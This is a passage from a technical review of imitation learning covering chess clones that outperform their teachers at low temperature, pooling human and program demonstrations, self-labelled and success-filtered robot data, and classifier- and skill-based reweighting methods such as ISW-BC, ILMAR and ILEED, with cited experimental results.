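Suppose that 100 players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other 60 make mistakes. A network that has learned their frequencies exactly gives the best move a probability of 0.4. What happens at lower temperatures depends on whether the players make different mistakes or the same one:

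| Temperature | Chance of best move, if 15 players make each of four mistakes | Chance of best move, if all 60 make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Sampling at low temperature therefore works like a vote in which the most popular move wins. If the players' mistakes are scattered across different moves, the best move can win with only 40 votes out of 100, and the network plays better than the typical player. But if the players all make the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote and the network plays worse.

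Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone using ordinary sampling cannot beat the best supervisor if all the supervisors face the same positions, because the clone's score in each position is then the average of theirs. This is the averaging result for exact clones, applied to single decisions. Consistent with the proof, the networks in their experiments passed their rating caps only at low temperatures.

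The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. For the network with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The network played Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, so a vote that prevents a few blunders can change many results.

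Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect vanished at 1500 because those players' moves were less varied. In positions common enough to measure, the variety of moves did fall as the cap rose. On this view, players rated 1000 play roughly like players rated 1500 who make random slips, but players rated 1500 differ from those rated 2000 in more than random slips. Alternatively, a network of this size, working only from the text of the moves, may be unable to play much better than 1500 whatever it learns from. Three caps are too few to separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also stress that low temperature only removes errors and is no evidence that a network can find ideas beyond those of its teachers.

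### Errors that players share

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes a similar effect in a family of chess networks that imitate people at particular ratings. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each version of Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from, and they compare the version for players rated 1100 to a committee of such players. That version still blunders, though. When a person makes a terrible mistake, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, so many of these errors can't be random slips.

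*Playing Dumb* gives more direct evidence of the errors that voting doesn't remove. Its dataset contains over a million positions in which Maia-2's most likely move is a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move at the highest. A low temperature would only make the model blunder more reliably in these positions at the lowest setting. The researchers chose the positions for this property, so their number doesn't measure how common shared errors are.

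Retraining only Maia-2's final layer on its own best moves raised the share of these positions it got right at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 can distinguish weak play from strong play because it receives the player's rating, which a network trained on an unlabelled pool does not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used invented facts to test the role of independent errors. They created 100 artificial experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and had a random wrong answer for each of the others. A language model trained on sentences from all of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20%. The wrong answers were so widely scattered that the correct answer was usually the most common one, even though only about one expert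 in five knew it.

### Why the results differ

Chess players in the same position choose from the same short list of legal moves, so it is easy to count how many would play each one. A good move is also usually good whoever plays it, although a change of plan may do some harm. Robot operators choose from a continuous range of movements and seldom choose exactly the same one. When they differ, often neither has made an error that a vote could remove. A quick approach and a slow approach both work, but a policy that alternates between them may reach the nut at the wrong moment.

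Pooling still hurt performance even though Guo and colleagues had turned off most of the random noise in their policies' actions during testing, and the network could represent up to five separate choices at each step. This doesn't rule out a better form of voting for robots, but it would probably have to choose a whole course of movement, because voting separately at each step could still combine two people's strategies.

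The chess models also had far more data to draw on. Lichess supplied about a billion games before the researchers applied the rating caps, while the robot policies had at most 100 demonstrations. Splitting so few demonstrations between two styles leaves little evidence about either. More data might eventually remove this disadvantage, although on Square the mixed set compared less well with the worse operators' set at 100 demonstrations than at 24.

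### A person and one biased controller

Pooling one person with a single steering program differs from pooling a crowd. A program with a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time it reaches the same state, so its errors concentrate on one action instead of scattering.

Suppose that in one state, the person acts correctly 70% of the time and makes each of three different mistakes 10% of the time. The program always makes the same mistake, one the person never makes. If the program supplies a fraction w of the records from that state, the correct action has probability 0.7(1 − w) and the program's mistake has probability w. At a very low temperature, the clone acts correctly every time if w is below 0.41 and never if it is above. If the person and the program supply equal shares, ordinary sampling is still correct 35% of the time.

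The clone's choice in a given state depends on each supervisor's share of the records in that state. In the lane-keeping example, the program supplied half of the drives but 98% of the records at the edge of the lane, so the clone would always copy it there. In the middle of the lane, a low temperature could remove the person's occasional slips even without the program's records. Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone of one supervisor who makes random errors can outperform that supervisor in the same way. A program would resemble the chess players only if its errors were random, like those caused by jitter in a motor.

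A mixture of a person and a program fits better with what Abreu and colleagues call *skill selection*, in which each supervisor supplies most of the data for the situations it handles best. For a situation x, let r<sub>a</sub> and r<sub>b</sub> be the two supervisors' average scores, and g<sub>a</sub> and g<sub>b</sub> their shares of the records from x. A clone that samples normally can beat both supervisors only if

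$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

On average, then, the better supervisor in each situation must also have more records there. This is necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

For example, suppose a test is half ordinary driving and half recoveries from the edge of the lane. The person handles 95% of the ordinary situations and 50% of the recoveries, and the program handles 70% and 90%. Overall, the person scores 72.5% and the program 80%. If each supplies half the records for each kind of situation, an exact clone scores 76.25%, between the two. If the person supplies 90% of the ordinary records and the program 90% of the recoveries, the clone scores 89.25% and beats both, without any change in temperature.

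This is consistent with the average-return result, which scores each supervisor on the situations that supervisor met. By that measure, the person scores 90.5% and the program 88%, and the clone's 89.25% is their average. The clone beats both supervisors on the test because each of them must also handle situations there that were usually left to the other.

SimScale's driving data had roughly this structure. People supplied the ordinary scenes, and a planner supplied the displaced ones, which were strictly filtered. The structure is reversed when a program often reaches the edge of the lane because it steers badly there. The program then supplies most of the records in the states where it is the worse supervisor.

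## Training on labels from a weaker controller or the policy itself

Engineers can often choose which states a program labels, and that choice can matter more than the program's overall performance. This is especially true of self-labelled data, which can come from a controller or a learned policy. Such data takes little effort to produce, so it can soon outnumber the human demonstrations it supplements.

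### Where the new information comes from

Suppose an engineer has a modest number of human drives for the lane-keeping car and wants more data without hiring another driver.

The engineer could record the steering program driving from start to finish. These runs add the states that the program reaches and whatever its author knew about driving, but they also add the program's faults. If the program brakes too late for sharp bends, the clone will learn to brake late wherever the program's records are common. The runs may also contain few of the clone's mistakes, because the program makes different ones.

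Alternatively, the engineer could use DAgger, with the program labeling states while the clone drives. This adds the states where the clone goes wrong to the training data, each labeled with a suggested recovery action. The clone copies the program's errors in those states and may be unable to reproduce labels that depend on facts it cannot observe.

The engineer could also let the clone drive and then train it only on the drives that stay in the lane. The clone chooses all the actions itself, and copying all of its drives exactly would not change how it performs, so the new information is mainly which drives succeeded. The clone keeps any bad habit that does not prevent success, such as weaving within the lane.

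Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, tried all of these on one task, in which a small robot arm moves a chess king between two named squares. Their scripted expert makes random errors and corrects them, somewhat as a person does, and succeeds in 93% of its simulated episodes. They trained the large model π0.5 on 10,000 of the expert's successful episodes, then fine-tuned it on human demonstrations from the real arm. With 128 human demonstrations, this policy succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts, compared with 2 of 25 for a policy trained without the simulated data. With 256, the gap narrowed to 14 to 17 successes with the simulated data, compared with 5 to 10 without it.

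The other data helped much less. In simulation, a monitor handed control to the scripted expert whenever the policy was about to fail. Training on about 1,000 of these corrected runs raised success from 30% to 35% on one set of tests but lowered it from 50% to 46% on an easier set. Adding the policy's own successful runs raised success on the harder set from 30% to 33%, which is within the margin of error.

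These comparisons had different starting points. The simulated policies had already learned from 1,000 of the script's demonstrations, so they had less left to learn from it. For the real arm, there were only human demonstrations, and the original π0.5 had never been trained on that type of arm.

### Own successes against more human demonstrations

In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) measured how useful a policy's own successes are as training data on five simulated tasks and two real ones. For each task, they trained a diffusion policy on a small set of human demonstrations and ran it until it had succeeded a set number of times. They discarded the failures and trained a new policy from scratch, drawing half of each training batch from the human data and half from the successes. For comparison, they trained another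 policy on a larger set of human demonstrations alone.

| Task | Human demonstrations, small and larger set | Small set alone | Small set and fewer own successes | Small set and more own successes | Larger human set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit square nut on peg | 10, 50 | 15.5% | 22.0% | 16.0% | 44.5% |
| Put soup in basket | 2, 5 | 16.5% | 33.5% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Put book in caddy | 2, 5 | 40.5% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 51.5% |
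| Stack bowls | 2, 5 | 50.5% | 59.5% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Put mug on plate | 2, 5 | 58.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| Hang tape on hook (real) | 20, 50 | 44% | 55% | 46% | 80% |
| Fit nut on peg (real) | 50, 100 | 44% | 58% | 64% | 53% |
| **Average** | | **38.4%** | **48.4%** | **48.7%** | **63.6%** |

Training on the policy's own successes added about 10 percentage points on average, while the extra human demonstrations added about 25. Collecting more of the policy's successes barely changed the average, even though some of the larger sets had several times as many. In the soup task, three more human demonstrations helped more than 100 of the policy's own successes did.

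The pattern did not hold on the mug task or the real-robot nut task, where training on the policy's own successes worked at least as well as adding the extra human data. Differences of less than about 10 points in simulation, or 14 on the real robot, could be due to chance in the test attempts.

Repeating the process usually brought little further improvement. On the tape task, success rose from 44% to 55% after one round, then fell to 50% after the second. The soup task was again an exception. Starting from two human demonstrations, the policy reached 78% after three rounds, compared with 54.5% from five human demonstrations alone.

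### How keeping only successes narrows the data

Mirchandani and colleagues also plotted where the tape and the nut were at the start of successful attempts. After retraining, these starting positions were less spread out, especially for the tape, and the robot's paths towards the object were straighter and more alike. The evidence is visual and comes from small samples of successes, 20 for the tape and 50 for the nut, with the spread not measured numerically. Since overall success rose on both tasks, the researchers think the policy became somewhat more reliable near the centre of the range.

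A simple example shows how filtering can cause this. Suppose the tape starts equally often near the centre of the table and near its edge, and the policy succeeds 90% of the time from the centre and 30% from the edge. In 200 attempts, it succeeds 90 times from the centre and 30 times from the edge. If the engineer keeps only the successes, 75% of the new data starts from the centre and 25% from the edge. Human demonstrations are split evenly, so mixing equal amounts of the two gives

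$$0.5\times75\%+0.5\times50\%=62.5\%\ \text{centre},\qquad 0.5\times25\%+0.5\times50\%=37.5\%\ \text{edge}$$

The edge has gained 30 demonstrations and lost none, but its share of the training data has fallen from 50% to 37.5%. A real network has limited training time and uses the same parameters for both regions, so it may now fit the centre better and the edge worse. An exact clone would be unaffected, because it learns the right frequencies for each starting position separately.

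The overall success rate can stay the same despite the change. If success rises to 95% from the centre and falls to 25% from the edge, the average remains 60%. In the next round, 79% of the successes would come from the centre.

The size of this effect is uncertain. When Mirchandani and colleagues varied the share of the policy's own successes in the training data between 25% and 75%, overall success hardly changed. In the example, the same change would have lowered the edge's share from about 44% to 31%.

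Long supervised training can also cause similar narrowing without any self-labelled data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tested a policy 32 times from each of 500 starting conditions at different stages of training. Late in training, the policy became more reliable in some conditions, but the number of conditions in which it never succeeded also rose. Narrowing after retraining therefore does not prove that the success filter caused it.

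Human demonstrations can fill the gap directly. Mirchandani and colleagues found that demonstrations from positions where the policy had failed helped more than the same number from random positions. The policy's own successes near those failures did not have this advantage.

A policy's own successes were more useful when they came from new situations. A policy trained on 50 human demonstrations succeeded 27% of the time with a different roll of tape. Adding 50 of its own successes with that roll to the training data raised this to 51%. The filter had kept the attempts where the policy happened to generalise, which gave the next policy examples that the human data lacked.

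### When filtering should improve a policy

Filtering for successful attempts can improve the policy when the attempts differ in something the policy controls, such as the choice of grasp. Suppose the robot can use either of two grasps from any starting position. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%, and the policy uses each half the time. It succeeds in 60% of attempts, and 75% of its successes use the better grasp. An exact clone of those successes therefore uses the better grasp 75% of the time and succeeds in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of attempts.

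The same 75/25 split that narrowed the starting positions now improves the policy, because it can choose its grasp but not where the tape starts. In general, if Q(s,a) is the chance of eventual success after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average chance from that state, cloning only the successes gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that an exact update of this kind cannot make performance worse. The relative improvement in each state depends on how much the policy's different actions affect its chance of success. In the grasping example, the improvement is 25%. If the policy always does the same thing, or its choices make no difference, the update barely changes it.

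Each repeat of the update triples the odds of choosing the better grasp. Success rises from 75% to 84% and then about 88%, approaching the better grasp's 90%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that repeated updates reach an optimal policy in a broad class of problems.

Robot experiments usually have too little data to approach this ideal. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) ran 20 rounds of 20 attempts each, and success levelled off after an initial rise. With so few attempts, a good but rare action may never appear among the successes. A policy that has learned to act consistently also gives the filter fewer different actions to choose from.

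*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) added a second judge that chooses between actions during the attempt. At the start of a task, a vision-language model draws a path for the gripper on the camera image. The policy then repeatedly proposes several short movements, and a program picks the one closest to the path. Zhang and Shah fine-tuned the policy on the runs that succeeded. On four real tasks, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on the same number of human demonstrations, from 20 to 100. They tested each policy only 20 times, so they could have missed fairly large differences.

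This result does not necessarily conflict with Mirchandani and colleagues' finding. The vision-language model added knowledge from outside the policy, and Zhang and Shah started from large pretrained policies instead of training from scratch.

### A planner that labels the learner's mistakes

A planner can supply actions in states where the policy fails, even if the policy would never find those actions itself. *Iterative Imitation Policy Improvement for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a planner to train a driving policy for roundabouts, intersections and merges. The policy first learned to imitate human driving from recorded traffic. It then drove one car while the others repeated their recorded movements, and a pseudo-expert based on A* search labelled some of the states the policy reached.

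1. The planner moves the car, on paper, to the closest point on a known route.
2. It searches through sequences of nine possible accelerations for the one with the lowest total cost.
3. It shifts the resulting path sideways so that it begins at the car's real position and gradually rejoins the route.

Each step of the search costs

$$w_1a^2+w_2\,\kappa v^2+w_3\,(v-v_g)^2+\text{Col}$$

Here, a is the acceleration, v the speed, κ the curvature of the route and v<sub>g</sub> the desired speed. The collision term Col is zero if the car stays clear of other vehicles and infinite if it hits one, and the weights w set the balance between the other terms.

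The labels are imperfect. The planner checks for collisions before shifting the path, so the shifted path could still lead to a collision. Yin and colleagues say this is rarely a problem because the car is usually close to the route. The planner also has access to the other cars' future movements, so there may be an imitation gap.

Labelling every frame would have taken weeks, so in one version Yin and colleagues labelled only the moments leading up to a crash. They copied each new label ten times to give it more weight and repeated the process for ten rounds. The average success rate over seven test locations rose from 56% to 84%, with gains between 14 and 44 percentage points at each location. Collisions with kerbs almost disappeared, but collisions with other vehicles remained more common, partly because the recorded cars could not react and sometimes hit the policy's car from behind.

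Imperfect labels could help this much because the alternative was so poor. The reasoning is the same as for the car at the edge of the lane. Let h be the fraction of drives that reach an unfamiliar state, q the clone's chance of finishing safely from there, and c its chance if it copies the controller. If the new labels don't change how it drives elsewhere, the overall success rate changes by

$$h\,(c-q)$$

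The controller therefore needs to be better than the clone in that state, but it doesn't need to be as good as a person. Just before a crash, q is close to zero, so even a mediocre planner helps. In ordinary driving, the clone might already succeed 99% of the time, so copying a planner that succeeds 95% of the time would make it worse.

SimScale's planner labels also helped mostly by adding new states. Yin and colleagues did not try human labels in the same states, so their experiment cannot separate the value of the states from that of the labels. Success improved for about five rounds, then levelled off and fell slightly at some locations. Yin and colleagues think the added data had begun to distort the original distribution of human driving.

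### When self-labelled data makes a policy worse

An imperfect success filter gives the least reliable data to the policies that most need improvement, because more of their attempts are failures that it can wrongly accept. For a sock-folding task, Mirchandani and colleagues trained a classifier to judge the final images, and it was wrong about 15% of the time. Their policy folded the sock correctly in about 30% of attempts. If the classifier misjudges successes and failures at the same rate, it correctly accepts 25.5% of all attempts (0.30 × 0.85) and wrongly accepts 10.5% (0.70 × 0.15), so about 29% of the accepted attempts are failures. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the same classifier would accept a set with only 2% failures.

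Even correctly labelled successes can contain movements slightly worse than a person's, which matters most when a task has a step that requires precision. In the simulated nut task with 50 human demonstrations, one round of retraining raised the robot's success at moving the nut from 67.5% to 99.5%, but its success at the whole task fell from 44.5% to 38.5%. After four rounds, whole-task success was 35%. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that small changes in the robot's actions made the final insertion harder.

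Adding data from behavior not aimed at the task can be much more damaging. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined expert demonstrations with a larger amount of human "play", in which people moved objects around without completing the task. Policies cloned from both almost never succeeded on five simulated tasks, while policies cloned from the expert demonstrations alone succeeded 14% of the time. The policies trained on both copied the recorded actions, most of which served no particular goal.

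### Using non-expert data to find a way back

Play data still shows how objects move, so Huang and colleagues used it to learn how to return to situations that the expert demonstrations covered. Their method, RISE, uses offline reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for every other action. An action in the play data therefore has value only if it leads towards expert states. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, a state 10 steps from the expert data is worth about 90% as much as one within it, and a state 50 steps away is worth about 61% as much.

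The robot generates several possible actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This worked poorly on its own because recorded paths rarely pass through exactly the same state, which makes it hard to join a piece of play to an expert demonstration. RISE therefore makes the policy suggest similar actions in similar states, and also copies actions between states whose images look alike.

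The tests began from a wider range of positions than the expert demonstrations:

| Task and non-expert data | Clone of experts | Clone of everything | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks, play | 14% | 0.4% | 49% |
| Three simulated tasks, poor or failed demonstrations | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Real lampshade assembly, play | 17.5% | 45% | 82.5% |
| Real cloth folding, play | 0% | 8% | 24% |
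| Real table-leg assembly, poor or failed demonstrations | 25% | 0% | 50% |

People collected the non-expert data in the table, but the method also worked with a policy's own runs. Huang and colleagues added the successful runs to the expert data and the failed ones to the non-expert data. Over two rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 60% on the lampshade task and from 26% to 49% on a simulated assembly task.

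Sharing actions between similar states reduces precision. RISE raised success on a simulated threading task only from 17% to 23%. Huang and colleagues note that an engineer has to know which parts of a task can tolerate less precise actions.

### Learning from failures after deployment

Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation*, used a policy's successes and failures during deployment. For each of four simulated tasks, they trained a policy on 200 human demonstrations and recorded 500 of its runs. They then trained a *critic*, a network that estimates how likely a sequence of eight actions is to lead to success. To give the critic more to learn from than a single result per run, they also trained it to predict how the scene would change.

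The critic marks the top 40% of sequences by value as good and the bottom 40% as bad, and leaves the rest unmarked. Human demonstrations always count as good. The policy learns from all the sequences, with the mark as an extra input. In use, the policy always receives the "good" mark and proposes 12 sequences, and the critic chooses one. This way, the policy can learn what bad actions look like without reproducing them.

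| Training method | Square nut | Transport | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 78.8% | 84.0% | 74.3% |
| Clone all runs | 80.8% | 88.0% | 83.1% |
| Clone successes | 86.8% | 89.2% | 87.2% |
| Clone successes and useful parts of failures | 88.4% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| RISE | 86.0% | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 93.2% | 96.0% | 92.6% |

All the methods after the first also kept the human demonstrations, and some of their gains came from longer training. When Ren and colleagues gave the original policy the same amount of extra training on human data alone, it reached 84.0% on the square nut task and 86.4% on the transport task. Cloning the successes added less than three points to either result.

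The critic needed failed runs in its training data, because a critic trained without them has little basis for telling good actions from bad ones. With the human demonstrations and 100 successful runs, the method scored 77.6% on the square nut, slightly below the original policy. Adding only 50 failures raised the score to 88.0%.

An unreliable critic can also reduce performance. On the transport task, Ren and colleagues used a simpler critic to choose among the original policy's suggested actions. The original policy succeeded 84.0% of the time without a critic, but only 79.2% when the critic chose from four suggestions and 58.8% when it chose from 16. More suggestions gave the critic more chances to pick a bad action that it overrated.

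Failed runs can also supply training labels if their actions are corrected. *Learning from Failure* (2026) used models trained on human videos to work out better actions for the states where a robot had failed. Average success on five real tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round of 20 new episodes, and to 85.3% after a second round of 20.

### Disturbing the human operator

An engineer can also use a weak policy to create difficult states while a person supplies the actions. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network that adds small disturbances to a teleoperator's commands, as Sha and colleagues' copilot adds corrections. Each disturbance lasts half a second, long enough for the person to notice and correct it. The recordings contain recoveries from many small errors, as with the noise injection in DART.

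Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the network to help complete the task, although its purpose is to create mistakes. Early on, it has little data, so its attempts to help are often wrong. They expect these errors to resemble those of a policy later trained on the same data. As the network improves, the disturbances shrink and it begins to assist the operator.

They compared this with ordinary teleoperation and with random disturbances, keeping the amount of data for each task the same. These are the success rates of clones trained on each dataset:

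| Real task | Ordinary teleoperation | Random disturbance | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cable through a port | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balance two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Remove a key from a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The averages cover five separate rounds of data collection for the cable and keyboard tasks and nine for the cubes, with 20 tests of each policy. The difference on the keyboard task is small enough to be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the learned disturbances produced better clones even though the operators succeeded slightly less often while collecting the data.

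The timing of the corrections may explain why the learned network worked better than random disturbances. In the cube task, most of the corrections it prompted came while the operator was placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures occur. With random disturbances, many came after the release, when the arm was already moving away.

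## Reweighting supervisors in a fixed dataset

When an engineer has a pool of recordings and cannot collect more, one remaining option is to change how much each record counts. Weighted behavioural cloning multiplies each record's logarithmic loss by a weight w:

$$L_w(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(s_i,a_i)\,\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary cloning, a weight of 0 removes a record, and a weight of 3 is like including it three times. If f(a|s) is how often action a occurs in the pool's records from state s, an exact clone follows

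$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{w(s,a)\,f(a\mid s)}{\sum_b w(s,b)\,f(b\mid s)}$$

Reweighting cannot add actions missing from the dataset, and it changes the exact clone only by changing the ratios between weights in the same state. If every record from the edge of the lane gets a weight of 0.01, the clone steers there just as before, because the factor cancels. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so it would probably fit those records less well.

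The simplest choice is a constant weight for each supervisor, like the tenfold weight on the person's records in the lane-keeping example. The engineer needs to know only which supervisor recorded each episode, and can choose the constants by training and testing several clones. But a supervisor who drives well on open road and badly at the edge gets the same weight in both places. Balancing the supervisors also doesn't remove every drawback of pooling their data, since the one Guo and colleagues found persisted when both groups of robot operators had equal weight.

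### Weights from a classifier

Xu and colleagues introduced DWBC in 2022, and Li, Xu and colleagues developed ISW-BC in 2023 alongside their theory of pooled cloning. Both methods start with a small *trusted* set from a known expert and a large *untrusted* set of unknown quality. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its output to weight each record.

Let p<sub>T</sub>(s,a) and p<sub>U</sub>(s,a) be the frequencies of a state and action in the trusted and untrusted sets. If the sets are the same size, the probability that a record of that pair is trusted is

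$$c=\frac{p_T}{p_T+p_U},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{p_T}{p_U}$$

ISW-BC uses this ratio as the weight. Multiplying the untrusted frequency p<sub>U</sub> by p<sub>T</sub>/p<sub>U</sub> gives p<sub>T</sub>, so the reweighted untrusted set has the same distribution as the trusted one but may contain far more records. A record with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. According to Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, the method works only if the untrusted set includes behaviour like the expert's, and Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that it does.

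Yoon and Seo show how a shortage of trusted records biases the classifier. If there are β untrusted records for each trusted one, the output of the best classifier for the raw pool is p<sub>T</sub>/(p<sub>T</sub> + βp<sub>U</sub>). An action equally likely in both sets should get 0.5, but with β = 100 it gets 0.0099.

In principle, this bias is easy to correct because it divides every ratio c/(1 − c) by the same β, so the untrusted records keep their relative weights. Averaging the classifier's loss over each set separately removes the factor. The bias does harm when a method applies a fixed cutoff. For example, Yoon and Seo restrict the classifier's output to between 0.01 and 0.99. With β = 100 and no correction, an action equally common in both sets would get the same minimum weight as a useless one.

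When the trusted set is small, a flexible classifier can also memorise its records and reject similar actions by the same expert, which rescaling cannot fix. Yoon and Seo therefore add a penalty that pulls the classifier towards a separate estimate of p<sub>T</sub>/(p<sub>T</sub> + p<sub>U</sub>). They make this estimate by training a clone on each set to get the action probabilities and fitting a mixture of bell curves to each set's states. They compared their classifier with ISW-BC's on four simulated robots, using 10,000 expert examples. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, their classifier averaged 80.7 and ISW-BC's averaged 76.2.

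They also varied the untrusted data and tested the clones with random noise added to the robot's state. With strong noise, the average score was only 8 when the untrusted data came from a mixture of expert and half-trained policies. It rose to 30 with more data from a half-trained policy, to 38 with data from earlier in training, and to 50 with data from a random policy. With weak noise, scores ranged only from 76 to 82. Data from poor supervisors can apparently help a clone when noise pushes it into unfamiliar states. However, the more varied pools were also larger, and the experiments included no unweighted clone trained on the same pools, so the gain may not come from the weights. All the supervisors in these experiments were learned policies.

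Another difficulty is that the untrusted set may contain good records, and a classifier that learns to reject the whole set may reject those too. *Positive-unlabelled learning* treats the untrusted set as a blend in which a fraction η of the records are good. If L is the average of −log(1 − c), which is the classifier's loss for failing to reject a record, then

$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{bad}}=L_{\text{untrusted}}-\eta\,L_{\text{trusted}}$$

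The engineer can therefore train the classifier to reject bad records without knowing which ones they are, but has to supply a value for η.

DWBC already uses this technique, but Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* that DWBC's performance on a simulated hopping robot varied considerably with the amount of good data in the untrusted set. Their method, ROIDA, clones only the untrusted records that score above a threshold. It uses the rest in offline reinforcement learning to find ways back to states the expert visited, much as RISE does with play data.

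### Good actions unlike the expert's

If the person never drove at the edge of the lane, p<sub>T</sub> is zero there, so the program's records from there get a weight of zero, however well it steered back. Fan, He and colleagues (2024) make this objection to weighting records by their resemblance to an expert's in *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker*. They argue that an action is worth copying if it is better than what the clone would currently do, even if the expert would have done something else.

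Their method, ILMAR, trains a ranker C(s, a, b) to estimate the probability that action a is better than action b in state s. There are no scores to learn from, so the training pairs rest on two assumptions: the expert's action beats the clone's, and any recorded or cloned action beats a random one. The weight is then

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}C(s,a,\pi(s)) & \text{if this exceeds } 1/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

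where π(s) is the clone's current action. A mediocre action can count early in training and drop out once the clone has overtaken it. A second training signal adjusts the ranker so that each update to the clone makes it better at predicting the trusted demonstration.

Fan and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots that walk or hop, with a single trusted demonstration. The untrusted set always contained 400 expert demonstrations, plus 100, 400 or 1,600 from four weaker versions of the expert. These are average scores, again with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the expert:

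| Weak share of untrusted set | Unweighted clone | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILMAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.4 | 65.6 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 50% | 89.3 | 67.5 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| 80% | 71.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 93.2 |

Weighting gave almost no benefit when only a fifth of the untrusted set was weak. The averaging result for exact clones predicts unweighted scores of about 92, 79 and 66, and the real clones scored somewhat higher. DWBC's scores varied between robots, which its averages don't show. Even with 80% weak data, it came close to the expert on two robots and beat ILMAR on both, but it reached only about half the expert's score on the other two.

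ILMAR's lead in the hardest setting is partly due to Fan and colleagues tuning it separately for each robot. With five trusted demonstrations and without this per-robot tuning, ILMAR still clearly beat ISW-BC, 90.9 to 84.9. ILMAR also needs the ranker's assumptions. When only the trusted demonstration guided the weights, it scored 58.6, worse than with no weighting.

The results do not establish the argument about unfamiliar states. Every untrusted set contained 400 hidden expert demonstrations, so ILMAR may have performed better because it identified those more reliably. A direct test would remove these demonstrations and check whether the clone still learned useful actions from the weaker policies. It's also unclear how well the ranker can rank actions in states the expert never visited, since its only training pairs there compare recorded or cloned actions with random ones.

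### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

ILEED, a method from 2022 by Beliaev and colleagues, needs no trusted demonstrations, only a record of who gave each one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe its model. Each demonstrator i has a skill ρ<sub>i</sub>(s) between 0 and 1 that can vary from state to state. In state s, the demonstrator follows a shared good policy π* with probability ρ<sub>i</sub>(s), and otherwise picks one of the K possible actions at random:

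$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{K}$$

ILEED finds the skills and the good policy together by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. Although the model contains no explicit weights, differentiating its loss shows that each record affects π* as if it had the weight

$$w_i(s,a)=\frac{\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+(1-\rho_i(s))/K}$$

This weight is the probability that the action came from the good policy π* rather than a random choice. Suppose there are ten possible actions and the demonstrator's skill is 0.6. An action that π* takes half the time gets a weight of 0.88, and one it takes 1% of the time gets 0.13.

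The assumption of random mistakes fits a careless person better than a faulty program. In the earlier example, the person acts correctly 70% of the time and makes each of three mistakes 10% of the time, while the program always takes a fifth, wrong action. If both supply the same number of records from that state and no other actions are possible, the model fits best when it treats the program as perfectly skilled, because the program is consistent, and the person as acting at random. The person would have to supply about 71% of the records to reverse this. ILEED can share information between states, which might help if the program agrees with the person elsewhere.

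Pan and colleagues compared ILEED with ordinary cloning on data from six artificial demonstrators. Each demonstrator supplied 5,000 records, drawn from the same good policy and the same weak one in different proportions. The good policy's share ranged from 10% to 90%, and half of all the records were good. The clones' scores are averages over the last five saved versions:

| Simulated robot | Good policy | Weak policy | Unweighted clone | ILEED |
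|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,342 | 1,428 |
| Half-cheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 2,318 | 1,526 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 21 | 17 |
| Walker | 5,639 | 554 | 308 | 440 |

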